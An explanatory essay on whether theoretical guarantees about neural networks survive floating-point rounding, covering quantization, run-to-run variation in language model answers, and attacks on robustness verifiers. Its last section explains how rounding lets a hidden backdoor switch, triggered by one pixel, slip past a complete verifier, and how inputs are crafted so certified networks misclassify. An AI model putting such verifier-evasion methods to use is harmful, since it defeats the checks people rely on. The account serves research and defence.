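# Do theoretical guarantees about neural networks survive finite precision arithmetic?

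## What is finite precision, and why do proofs about neural networks usually ignore it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer, called activations, are the inputs of the next. Training finds the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples.

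A theoretical guarantee is a theorem about the function a network computes, or about the procedure that trains it. For instance, researchers have proved that particular image classifiers keep their answer under every small change to particular images, and that certain kinds of network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the machine learning literature defines a network as a function on real numbers, which can have endless digits and obey exact arithmetic. Computers use finite precision, meaning that they store each number in a fixed number of bits, today anywhere from 64 down to 4, and round any result that does not fit. Whether a theorem about exact arithmetic stays true under rounding depends on the theorem and on some details of the rounding.

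### Numbers in a fixed number of bits

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in base 2. The machine stores a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. FP4, the smallest format in the table below, is small enough to write out. It has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and its values from zero upward are

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6.

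The gaps widen as the numbers grow, from 0.5 between 1 and 2, to 1 between 2 and 4, to 2 between 4 and 6. In every floating-point format, the spacing doubles at each power of two. A rounding error can therefore be large when the number is large, but its size relative to the number stays under a fixed limit, called the unit roundoff and written u. In a format with p significant bits, rounding to the nearest value gives u = 2^-p.

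| Format | Significant bits p | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Unit roundoff u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| FP32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6.0 × 10^-8 |
| FP16 | 11 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 | 0.00049 |
| BF16 | 8 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0039 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 0.016 | 448 | 0.0625 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 57,344 | 0.125 |
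| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |

The significant bits in the table include a leading 1 that the hardware does not store, because every normal number has one. The codes after FP8 and FP4 give the numbers of exponent bits (E) and stored fraction bits (M).

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently between range and precision. BF16 keeps the exponent range of FP32 by giving up precision. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, trace this choice to experiments at Google, which suggested that limited range harms training more than low precision does. The two FP8 formats differ in a similar way. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) proposed E4M3 for weights and activations, and the wider-ranging E5M2 for gradients, which the training procedure uses to determine which way to move each weight.

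The IEEE 754 standard, from 1985, requires each basic operation in FP64 and FP32 to return the exact result, correctly rounded. The rounding rules for newer formats are less settled. Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, graded formats from A to F on how fully their definitions specify the rounding of results. BF16 got an F, meaning no rounding specification at all. The only A went to P3109, a proposed IEEE standard for machine learning formats that no hardware yet implements. IEEE Working Group P3109's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) reached version 4.0 in June 2026 and is still a draft.

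### How far a computed sum can miss

Numerical analysts reason about rounding with one short formula. If "op" is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

So the computed result differs from the exact result by a relative error d, whose size is at most u. The value of d depends on x and y, so it isn't known in advance, but the bound on its size is enough for proofs. Boldo and colleagues call this the standard model and warn against doing critical calculations in any number system that violates it.

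It has two exceptions. The first is overflow, when a result is too big for the format. In FP16, 300 × 300 overflows because 90,000 is more than 65,504, and under IEEE rules the answer becomes infinity. FP8 E4M3 has no infinity, so an out-of-range conversion gives either 448 or "not a number", depending on a setting. FP4 has neither infinity nor "not a number", so conversions usually clamp the value to 6.

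The other exception is at the bottom of the range. Below the smallest normal number come the subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits, and no relative limit holds for them. The repair is an extra term:

computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d) + h,

where |h| is at most half the smallest positive number in the format. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the limit on h as 2^-150 for FP32 and 2^-25 for FP16. Only multiplication and division need it, since a sum or difference that lands among the subnormals is exact. Some hardware skips subnormals altogether and flushes them to zero, which changes the constant.

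A network spends most of its time on sums of products, w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn, so the useful question is how the error builds up over n of them. Follow a single product. It picks up one factor (1 + d) when the machine multiplies, and at most n − 1 more from the additions it goes through on the way to the total. That is n factors at most, so no product ends up altered by a relative amount of more than (1 + u)^n − 1. Adding up the worst cases gives

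|computed − exact| ≤ ((1 + u)^n − 1) × (|w1x1| + … + |wnxn|),

plus a very small term for subnormal products. While n × u is well below 1, the factor in front is roughly n × u. The bound holds for any order of addition. Murray keeps the exact factor (1 + u)^n − 1 in place of the more familiar nu / (1 − nu), because the exact one stays valid even when n × u reaches 1 or more.

For a plausible layer width of n = 4,096, the factor in FP32 is about 0.00024, so the bound is informative. In FP16, n × u is 2 and the factor is more than 6, so the bound allows an error more than six times the sum of the products' absolute values, which makes it useless. The computed sum can still be accurate, because the bound assumes that every rounding error has the same sign, and in practice many of them cancel. An old rule of thumb from F. B. Hildebrand, quoted as an epigraph to *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002),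 gets a realistic estimate by replacing the number of roundings with its square root. Some hardware also reduces the error. The matrix units that Agullo and colleagues describe take FP16 or BF16 inputs but keep the running total in FP32.

The right-hand side of the bound contains the absolute values of the products. If large positive and negative products cancel, the true total may be tiny, but the permitted error is still proportional to the large products.

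### The order of addition

The extreme case of cancellation fits on one line. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

The exact value of (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 1. FP64 returns 1, but FP32 returns 0. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so its values just above 2^24 are 2 apart, and it cannot represent 2^24 + 1. It rounds the sum down to 2^24, and the subtraction then gives 0.

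The same sum in FP32 gives 1 if it is reordered as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, because the two large numbers then cancel first. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ even in the same format.

A graphics processor splits a long sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the partial totals. How it splits and combines them depends on the chip and the software library, and can vary with how many inputs it handles at once (the batch size). On some systems the order of the additions changes from run to run. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of 4- to 8-bit formats backed by most of the large chip makers, but it leaves both the order of operations and the internal precision of a sum of products to whoever builds the hardware. Two chips can therefore both follow the specification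 and return different numbers. Boldo and colleagues complain that the arithmetic of machine learning hardware often lacks clear documentation, so researchers have to work out its behaviour from specially designed test sums, and that this makes it very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on the hardware.

The execution environment is everything that determines how results are rounded: the number format, hardware, library, batch size and order of operations. Anyone who wants to know exactly what a network computes has to know all of these.

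### Quantization

The rounding so far happens during the calculation. Quantization is a deliberate, much coarser rounding of the weights (sometimes the activations as well), which engineers apply to make a trained network smaller and faster. The usual recipe is to scale, round and clip. For a 4-bit grid of whole numbers from −7 to 7,

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s), −7, 7),

where s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring grid values, and "clip" replaces anything beyond −7 or 7 by the nearer end. Here are four weights with s = 0.1.

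| Weight w | w / s | After rounding | After clipping | Quantized weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 9.2 | 9 | 7 | 0.7 |

The small weight has been rounded to zero, and the large one has lost almost a quarter of its value. A larger scale, s = 0.92 / 7 or about 0.131, preserves the large weight, but 0.31 becomes 0.26 and −0.48 becomes −0.53. Choosing the scale to fit one large weight makes the grid coarser for all the others that share it.

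For this reason, the MX formats give each block of 32 values its own power-of-two scale. If 0.92 is the largest weight in its block, the specification's rule for FP4 sets the scale to 0.125, and the same four weights become 0.25, −0.5, 0.0625 and 0.75. The largest weight still gets clipped, because 0.92 / 0.125 is 7.36 and FP4's largest value is 6.

Quantization is also many-to-one. With s = 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, and FP32 has about 3.4 million numbers in that interval. The quantization cell is the set of all full-precision weights that round to the same quantized weights. For the four weights in the table, it is a four-dimensional box in which the first weight is between 0.25 and 0.35, the second between −0.55 and −0.45, the third between −0.05 and 0.05, and the fourth above 0.65, with no upper limit because of clipping. (If the software computes s from the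 weights, the cell has a more complicated shape, because changing the largest weight changes the grid.) Testing the full-precision network covers only one point in this box, although every point in it gives the same quantized network.

Round-to-nearest, the rule in all these examples, rounds 3.1 to 3 every time, so the small remainder is always lost. In training, this can erase small weight updates. Stochastic rounding rounds 3.1 to 3 with probability 0.9 and to 4 with probability 0.1, so the average result is 3.1. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026) report in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* that, with high probability, its error over a sum of n terms grows only like the square root of n, while the worst-case error for round-to-nearest grows like n.

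### A small theorem that breaks

SoftSign is a nonlinear function that some networks use in place of more expensive ones:

softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

Over the real numbers it never decreases, because its slope, 1 / (|x| + 1)^2, is always positive.

Manino and colleagues wrote the function as one line of C code in FP32 and gave a pair of inputs for which the theorem is false. At x = 15, the code returns exactly 0.9375 (15/16). At x = 15.00000286, three FP32 values higher, it returns a smaller output, 0.93749994.

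Rounding in the denominator causes this. The exact value of |x| + 1 is 16.00000286, but FP32 values just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and this number falls exactly halfway between two of them. The tie-breaking rule rounds it up to 16.00000381. The true function rises by about 0.00000001 between the two inputs, but the slightly larger denominator lowers the quotient by more than that, and the last rounding takes the result down to the next FP32 value below 0.9375.

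The theorem describes a different function from the one the program computes. The calculus is correct, and the program has no bug, since each operation did what IEEE 754 requires.

### Two networks with the same weights

The real-arithmetic network is the mathematical function that defines the network, computed without rounding. The deployed network is the function that a given execution environment computes from the same weights. Szász and colleagues write the real-arithmetic network as a function of the input and the weights, and add the environment as a third argument for the deployed network. They define the deployed network's output as the set of all results that have some chance of appearing when the order of addition varies from run to run.

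There are decent reasons for proving things about the real-arithmetic network. Calculus and ordinary algebra work on it. Many robustness proofs, for example, rely on a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Murray points out that the deployed network has no such cap, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The real-arithmetic network is also a single object, whereas the deployed network differs from one environment to the next, and the person doing the proof often can't know which version will matter. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, a common file format for passing networks between programs, does not record enough about the implementation to determine which one that will be.

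The other reason is that rounding error hardly mattered for a long time. Scientific computing treated FP32 and FP64 as the baseline for decades, and an error in the eighth or sixteenth digit rarely changes a conclusion. This reason has become weaker as formats have shrunk. The unit roundoff u is about 10^-16 in FP64 but 1/4 in FP4. Boldo and colleagues observe that overflow and total loss of accuracy, which are relatively rare in FP64, can occur very quickly in small formats.

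Three things can happen to a theorem about a neural network when that network runs on real hardware, and SoftSign can illustrate all three.

The guarantee can fail. "SoftSign never decreases" is false in FP32, and the claim is fragile because it leaves no room for error. Exact symmetries are fragile for the same reason. In theory, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have such a symmetry when no position information is added, so shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs to match. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that floating-point transformers can break this symmetry, because the attention layers add up their terms in order and the order affects the result.

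A guarantee can also hold because its margin is larger than the rounding error. Over the reals, softsign(15) exceeds softsign(14) by about 0.004. Rounding in FP32 changes each value by roughly a ten-millionth at most, so the inequality still holds. Similarly, Murray studied three ordinarily trained image classifiers for which a method based on real arithmetic had certified many test images as robust. A search at the standard perturbation size found no certified image whose label the FP32 network would change. But the method doesn't check that the margin is large enough, and Murray did obtain false certificates with weights chosen by an adversary.

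A guarantee can also hold once it is restated for the arithmetic in use. Park and colleagues proved that floating-point transformers can represent every function with the shuffling symmetry as long as the input sequence is short enough, a condition that the real-number theorem does not need. For SoftSign, the restatement takes a few lines. The code rounds once in the addition and once in the division, so each computed value is within about 2u of the true one, and the computed output can fall by at most about 4u when the input rises. This bound is 0.00000024 in FP32, about four times the drop that Manino and colleagues found, and 0.002 in FP16.

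## How much does rounding change what a language model says?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit is higher than another's by g, that token is e^g times as probable. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, and users select it by setting the temperature parameter to zero.

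In ordinary use, with no adversary, a deployed network can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even with greedy decoding. In real arithmetic, the answer would be the same every time, because nothing in greedy decoding is random. Many people assume this also holds in practice, and researchers rely on it when they run a benchmark once and publish the score.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

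Suppose the two leading candidates for the next word are "probably" and "likely", with exact logits of 20.070 and 20.050. Between these two words, the probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so each logit rounds to 20 if it is below 20.0625 and to 20.125 if it is above. Here is what two orders of addition might produce.

| | "probably" | "likely" | Chosen token |
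|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logit | 20.070 | 20.050 | probably |
| First order, before the last rounding | 20.075 | 20.048 | |
| First order, stored in BF16 | 20.125 | 20 | probably |
| Second order, before the last rounding | 20.060 | 20.066 | |
| Second order, stored in BF16 | 20 | 20.125 | likely |

The errors before the last rounding are at most 0.016, but they move the two logits across the halfway point. "Likely" then becomes part of the text from which the network computes every later token, so the two answers may continue to differ. In FP32 the spacing is 65,536 times finer, and errors smaller by that factor could not close a gap of 0.02.

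*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two BF16 runs of the same prompt in which different tokens ranked first. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

The condition for a flip takes one line of algebra, which Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state as a proposition. Let z(a) be the leading logit in one environment and z(b) a rival's, and let e(a) and e(b) be the amounts by which they change in another environment. Then b overtakes a exactly when

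e(b) − e(a) > z(a) − z(b).

So no flip can happen while the margin is more than twice the largest change in any logit.

In practice, flips occur at steps where the two leading logits are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, over the same passages of text alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. The gap between the two leading logits was below 0.05 at all 62, but at only 4.3% of steps overall. In a comparison of formats on one NVIDIA L4 chip, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest shift they could detect in the gap was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32, which exactly matches the ratios of the spacing between adjacent representable numbers in those formats.

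Even a flip rate of 0.19% per step can matter, because an answer has many steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements of 0.3% to 1.3% on five models. If flips occurred independently at 0.3% per step, a 1,000-token answer would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### The same model in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured this effect on standard benchmarks. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, using two or four NVIDIA chips (L40S or A100) and batches of 8, 16 or 32, and repeated the whole set in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations for one reasoning model and one ordinary model. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics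 problems, and MATH500 is a set of 500.

| Model, benchmark and quantity | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24, accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Same, answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500, accuracy (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Same, answer length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24, accuracy (points) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
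| Same, answer length (tokens) | 211 | 48 | 0 |

The abstract describes the largest figures as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token difference in length, but these are standard deviations, so the full spread is wider. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores on 30 problems means that the best configuration solved at least 6 more problems than the worst.

The small size of AIME'24 explains much of this, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500 the same model's accuracy barely moved, even though more than 90% of its BF16 answers diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations. Output length also complicates the comparison between model types. Reasoning models do produce many near-ties, but Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens and capped the others at 2,048, so the reasoning models had far more tokens in which to diverge.

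FP32 cut the share of diverging MATH500 answers to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Sampling tokens at random and averaging accuracy over several runs reduces the effect of rounding but doesn't eliminate it. On MATH500, with four runs per configuration, the reasoning model's mean accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 runs, the standard deviation was higher in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the noise of a 30-problem test.

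### The same machine in two formats

Du and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and changed only the number format. They ran TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks and generated up to 256 tokens per prompt. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical output, but BF16 and FP16 gave identical answers for only 41% of prompts on GSM8K (school mathematics), 36% on HumanEval and 30% on MBPP (both programming).

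Du and colleagues conclude from two checks that rounding causes the divergence, and that the choice of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip, does not. In the first check, they switched PyTorch, the software library, between its loose and strict settings for determinism. The output in each format stayed the same to the last bit, and agreement between the formats stayed at 41%. In the second, they kept the BF16 weights and compared BF16 arithmetic with FP32 arithmetic, which gave 42% agreement.

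The second check isolates the effect of rounding less well than they suggest, because switching to FP32 also changes the kernels. But Yuan and colleagues saw almost no divergence in FP32 when they changed the chips and batch sizes, so a change of kernel seems to matter little unless the rounding is coarse.

The gaps between the two leading logits fit this explanation. Where the GSM8K answers diverged, the gap was 0.039, compared with 5.733 at comparable steps in answers that agreed. In 30 of the 59 diverging answers, the two logits were exactly tied in BF16. The accumulated error inside the network was about the same size whether the answers diverged or agreed.

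Larger models were no more consistent. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different answers for between 49% and 100% of prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, every answer differed starting with the first token. Near-ties can't explain so large a difference, and Du and colleagues suspect it is a side effect of training in BF16.

How much a difference in the text matters depends on the task. With Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K prompts, 9 answers were correct only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the format determined whether 19% of the answers were right. The overall scores were 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, so comparing them would not reveal these changes. With Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66%, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in the two formats for 26.2% of problems, but both versions passed or both failed the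 tests on 97.6%.

### Why a server's answers vary

Most people use a language model through a server that handles many requests at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that a common explanation for the model's varying answers misses the main cause. That explanation blames thread timing. If a graphics chip adds each part of a sum as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run. The article quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation.

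The lab points out that running a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on timing. As a test, it multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same bits every time. It then multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, and the difference was the same on every run. This difference is less serious than it looks, because the absolute values of the products in each sum add up to about 2 billion, and most of that cancels.

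Batch size matters because it changes how the kernel divides the work. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core on the chip busy, so each core computes whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which users can't see or control. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers.

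The lab then gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Tests can easily miss the effects of batching, because they may appear at one batch size or text length and not at another. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt diverged at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of 8 instead of alone, but the answers in batches of 32 and 128 matched the lone run exactly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching affected about 54% of steps in one model with texts of 256 tokens, but none with texts of 512.

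### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

The remedy is to add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a transformer that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication it used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

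Attention was harder because it sums terms over all the earlier tokens, and for a long text the kernel has to split that sum to run fast. The usual method chooses the number of pieces based on how busy the chip is, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

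With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test load of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used server program. Both groups did this work partly for reinforcement learning, where differences between training and inference software cause further problems.

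The guarantee covers one kind of chip and one version of the software. The lab notes that another chip or version of PyTorch may produce different numbers, so batch invariance does not remove all the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured. An attacker can exploit such hardware differences.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the kernels, fine-tuning it with a penalty on small gaps between the two largest logits. Token flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Near-ties became rarer, but those that remained were as easy to flip as before.

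### When the most probable token disappears

In the cases so far, a large enough margin would have protected the answer, but Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault in which it might not have. The company's Claude models compute next-token probabilities in BF16. On Google's TPU chips, which work natively in FP32, the compiler could carry out some of the operations in FP32 for speed. Different steps of the token selection therefore used different versions of the same probabilities and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Sometimes the most probable token dropped out of consideration.

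This can happen even without a near-tie. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.5007 and the runner-up has 0.3. One step computes the maximum in FP32 and gets 0.5007. The next step keeps every token whose probability is at least that maximum, but it uses BF16 probabilities, where 0.5007 rounds to 0.5. It therefore drops the best token, because 0.5 is less than 0.5007.

Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024, at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. That fault, not the rounding mismatch, degraded answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The other two issues in the postmortem were a routing error and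 a misconfigured server. Anthropic switched to the exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

### Repeatable and accurate are different things

A deterministic server makes the same rounding errors every time. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman from such a server, but its experiment cannot show whether exact arithmetic would have produced "Queens" or "New York City".

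TinyLlama's answers were perfectly repeatable in either BF16 or FP16, but they differed between the two formats on 59 of 100 GSM8K prompts. In real arithmetic, the network has only one answer to each prompt, except for exact ties. So at least one format departed from that answer on each of the 59 prompts, and one of the two must have done so on at least 30.

Agreement can also fall when the arithmetic becomes more precise, which makes it a poor measure of accuracy. Du and colleagues raised agreement on those prompts from 41% to 63% by recomputing the network's last layer in FP32 whenever the two leading logits were nearly tied. When they also moved the normalization step to FP32, agreement fell to 44%. The extra precision changed logits at steps where the two versions had already agreed, and some of those changes caused new divergences later in the text.

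To prove that a deployed network gives the same answer it would in real arithmetic, we need a bound on the error of every logit that is small enough to show that rounding never changes the highest-scoring token at any step. The proof fails if the top two logits are nearly tied at even one step of a long answer.

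## Can a network that was proved robust still be fooled?

An image classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score, as in one step of greedy decoding. In many networks, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the answer. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. They proposed many defences, but later attacks broke a lot of them, and some researchers turned to proofs.

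The property they try to prove is robustness. A classifier N is robust at an input x, within distance e, if

N(x') = N(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ e,

where N(x) is the class that N assigns to x. The distance ‖x' − x‖ is usually either the straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the largest change to any one pixel.

Testing can't establish robustness, because the region around a single image contains too many images to try. A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness, and a certificate is its statement that an input is robust. A verifier is sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and complete if it certifies all of them. A certificate is false if the deployed network gives some image in the region a different class from the original image.

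### How verifiers work

Exact solvers rely on a ReLU having only two states, on and off. When every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest margin is routine. The solver searches the combinations of states, discarding most of them in bulk, until it finds the smallest margin in the region. The network is robust at x exactly when that margin is positive, so the method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but it is slow. MIPVerify, an exact verifier from 2019, runs the search with a general-purpose optimization program such as Gurobi.

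Bound propagation is faster. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. These ranges include every value the neuron can take, but they are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods, such as CROWN, track some of the relations between neurons, but they are still incomplete, so they fail to certify some robust inputs.

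The Lipschitz check is faster still. Let m(x) be the margin over a competing class, and let L be a Lipschitz constant (a cap on the rate of change) for that margin. Within distance e the margin can fall by at most L × e, so x is robust if

m(x) > L × e

for every competing class. With a margin of 2.4 and L = 6, the check passes at e = 0.3, where L × e is 1.8, and fails at e = 0.5, where it is 3. The network may well be robust at 0.5 too. L comes from multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, which usually overestimates what the whole network does.

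Rounding can invalidate a robustness certificate in two ways. The verifier is a numerical program, so rounding errors may make its result wrong. Even if its computation is perfect, the certificate applies to the network in real arithmetic, but users run the network in finite precision.

### Errors in the verifier's own computation

Szász and colleagues note that bound-propagation methods often allow for their own rounding, whereas exact methods rely on solvers whose shortcuts can break soundness. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited that weakness in MIPVerify. They built a small network around a neuron that computes

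ω × B − ω + 1,

where B is the output of an earlier neuron and ω is at least 2^54. For about half of the inputs B is 1, so the exact result is 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets this right. A solver that computes ω + 1 − ω gets 0, for the same reason that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in FP32, and treats the neuron as permanently off. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

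The neuron can act as a switch for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the verification allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is enough to trigger the backdoor in any image. None of the images was therefore robust, yet MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% of the test images were open to attack, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

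Weights as large as 2^54 are easy to notice, but the attack also worked when Zombori and colleagues replaced them with products of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. They defended against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, which disrupts the cancellation without affecting a normal network's accuracy. About half the time, this leaves the switch stuck off. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

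Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, went after the certified radius, the largest e for which a verifier certifies an input. For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w · x + b, the exact radius is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

A computer rounds while evaluating this formula, so the radius it computes may be slightly too large. Jin and colleagues moved each image towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searched thousands of neighbouring floating-point values for one that changed the class. They trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell one pair of MNIST digits apart, and the attack succeeded against 44 of them, on up to 23.24% of the images.

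Most of those successes depend on a second rounding error, in the computed length of the change to the image. When Jin and colleagues counted only changes whose true length was certain to be within the radius, the attack worked on 11 of the 45 classifiers, for at most 0.16% of images. These cases still violate a guarantee that should have no exceptions, but they are much rarer.

They also attacked neural networks, using only the more lenient count. For each test image, they found an adversarial example just across the decision boundary, measured its distance from the image, and tested whether a verifier would certify the image as robust at that distance. An exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network, and the bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a tiny network. These tests don't show whether the wrong certifications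 came from rounding in the verifier, rounding in the network, or error in the measured distance.

### Errors in the network's execution

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the weights unchanged and looked for inputs on which the deployed network's output contradicts MIPVerify's result. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran both with five implementations of the convolution layers, all available through PyTorch.

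The search has three steps. First, it darkens a test image to the point where MIPVerify still certifies it but would not if it were darkened by another ten-millionth. MIPVerify then finds the image in the permitted region with the smallest margin, which is now close to zero. Finally, the search adds random changes of about 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that image and keeps those that reduce the margin, until rounding error makes the network assign the image to a different class.

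The attack fooled the network in 82 of 320 cases, using 32 images from each dataset on each implementation. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of 64 with plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so some of the disagreement between the proof and the network may come from the solver's own errors.

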